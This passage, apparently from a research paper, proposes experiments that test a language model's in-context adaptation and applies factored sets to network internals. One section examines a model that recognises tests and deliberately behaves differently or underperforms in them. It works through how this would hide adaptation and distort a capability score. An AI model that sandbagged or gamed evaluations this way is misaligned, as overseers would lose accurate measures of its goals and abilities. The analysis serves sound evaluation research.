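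The mouse example suggests how to test a language model for adaptation in context. Its context could begin with records of 50 earlier runs on the ice, each listing the move, the landing square and whether there was cheese. The model then chooses a move in a new run, and the experimenter deletes the new run afterwards. Each kind of intervention has a counterpart:

| In the mechanised graph | In the experiment |
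|---|---|
| Changing the slip rule or cheese rule | Changing p or q in the new run, and replacing the records with ones from the changed ice |
| Changing one run after the mouse has adapted | Overriding the move or landing square in the new run only |
| Measuring the decision rule | Counting how often the model moves right in many fresh contexts |

The slip rule and the cheese rule can each be high, low or cut, which makes nine combinations. Using 100 fresh contexts for each combination would give 900 choices, enough to run both terminal-edge tests and to distinguish a model that moves right 70% of the time from one that does so 30% of the time. Retraining a policy for every combination would take nine training runs. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Everitt and colleagues ran an experiment like this.

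As with the toy mouse's display, the result would depend on what the experimenter counts as the decision rule. The weights always compute the same function of the whole context, but the model's behaviour once the records are in place can change. Here, though, a natural place to divide the context is between the records of past runs and the run in progress.

Longer runs would make it harder to separate mechanisms from object-level variables. A model that stacks blocks may change its approach during a run after an action fails. An object-level variable then affects a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 stops with an error. One-move runs avoid this problem but are far simpler than the tasks language models actually perform.

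The experimenter also has to change the ice and the records together. If only the records change, the model will respond to false information, and the experiment will measure how it reacts to text. Even a perfect agent won't respond to a change in the ice that the records don't show.

### A model that recognises the test

All of these experiments rely on a system behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when this served its purposes. To do this, the system would need to suspect that it was being tested. An experiment on adaptation could make that easy to guess, because few real situations cut the link between an action and its effects, or repeat the same choice under nine slightly different sets of conditions.

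Suppose a model adapts to the ice in ordinary use, moving right 70% of the time when q is high and 30% when q is low, but always moves right when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will move right in 94% of them when q is high and 86% when q is low. The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 contexts per condition. If the model recognises every test, the cheese rule has no arrow to the decision rule, and the method finds no agent.

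Leave-one-out discovery can't correct for this by holding the model's suspicion fixed, because the experimenter would have to add "the model thinks this is a test" as a variable and be able to set it to "no" during a test. Changing the wording might sometimes work, but no one can be sure it did without reading the model's internal state. Newcomb's problem raised a similar difficulty, because the player's rule depended on whether the predictor was reading it.

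Everitt and colleagues' score can be too high or too low. In the tower example, the model averaged 16.2 cm and could have reached 16.8 cm. If it deliberately measured badly in the separate subtask, lowering the estimate of what it could reach to 16.2 cm, its score would rise from 0.67 to 1. If it held back even more on the subtask, the score would exceed 1, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a sign that they have misjudged a model's abilities. If it did its best on the subtasks but held back on the whole task, the score would fall.

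The world-model theorems are safer in one respect, because their conclusions follow only from good performance. A model that chooses well under many changes must have the information it needs to do so, whether or not it detects the test. Poor performance doesn't show that the information is missing, since the model could be concealing it.

Behaving differently in tests can itself be a form of adaptation. A model that does this because of the results' consequences would stop if it knew there were none. An experimenter could look for this by varying the consequences and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, although the model might recognise that as a test too.

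### Factored sets and the inside of a network

Garrabrant and colleagues write in 2024 that they are interested in applying their ideas to neural network interpretability, but don't develop this. Any application of factored sets would first have to treat a network's internal values as variables and its inputs as the source of randomness.

The network that stores two bits at an angle of 20 degrees is a small case that can be checked by hand. Take only the first of its two stored numbers, and suppose that the first bit is 1 in 30% of inputs and the second bit, independently, in 20%:

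| First bit | Second bit | First stored number | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 6% |

An observer who sees only this number can still work out both bits. There are three ways to sort its four values into two pairs. Pairing 0 with 0.34 gives the first bit, pairing 0 with 0.94 gives the second, and pairing 0 with 1.28 gives Equal. The first two groupings are independent, because 70% of inputs give 0 or 0.34, 80% give 0 or 0.94, and 56%, which is 70% of 80%, give 0. Neither grouping is independent of Equal. By the telegraph argument, the two bits come before Equal, so they are more basic.

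Using partitions spared the observer from searching for the right rotation, because a partition records only which inputs the numbers separate and ignores their size. This works only if the bits are uneven, because bits that are 1 half the time would leave the order undetermined, as fair coins did.

Several steps are missing between this example and a trained model. A single internal value in a large network can be different for nearly every input, so someone would first have to group its values, and there are far too many groupings to try them all. The frequencies also depend on the inputs. Few features of ordinary text are exactly independent, and if a researcher generates the inputs instead, the independences may come from the generator. Even with the right variables, there is no general procedure for deciding whether an order in structural time follows from the data.

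A single network's internal values would not be enough to find an agent, because the mechanisms have to vary. The contexts in the ice experiment could provide that variation, as the enclosures did for the mice, but an experimenter who wrote the records would already know the direction of influence. The method would be more useful on records of a model's ordinary use, where nobody has set the conditions, but someone would still have to work out which variables correspond to p and q.
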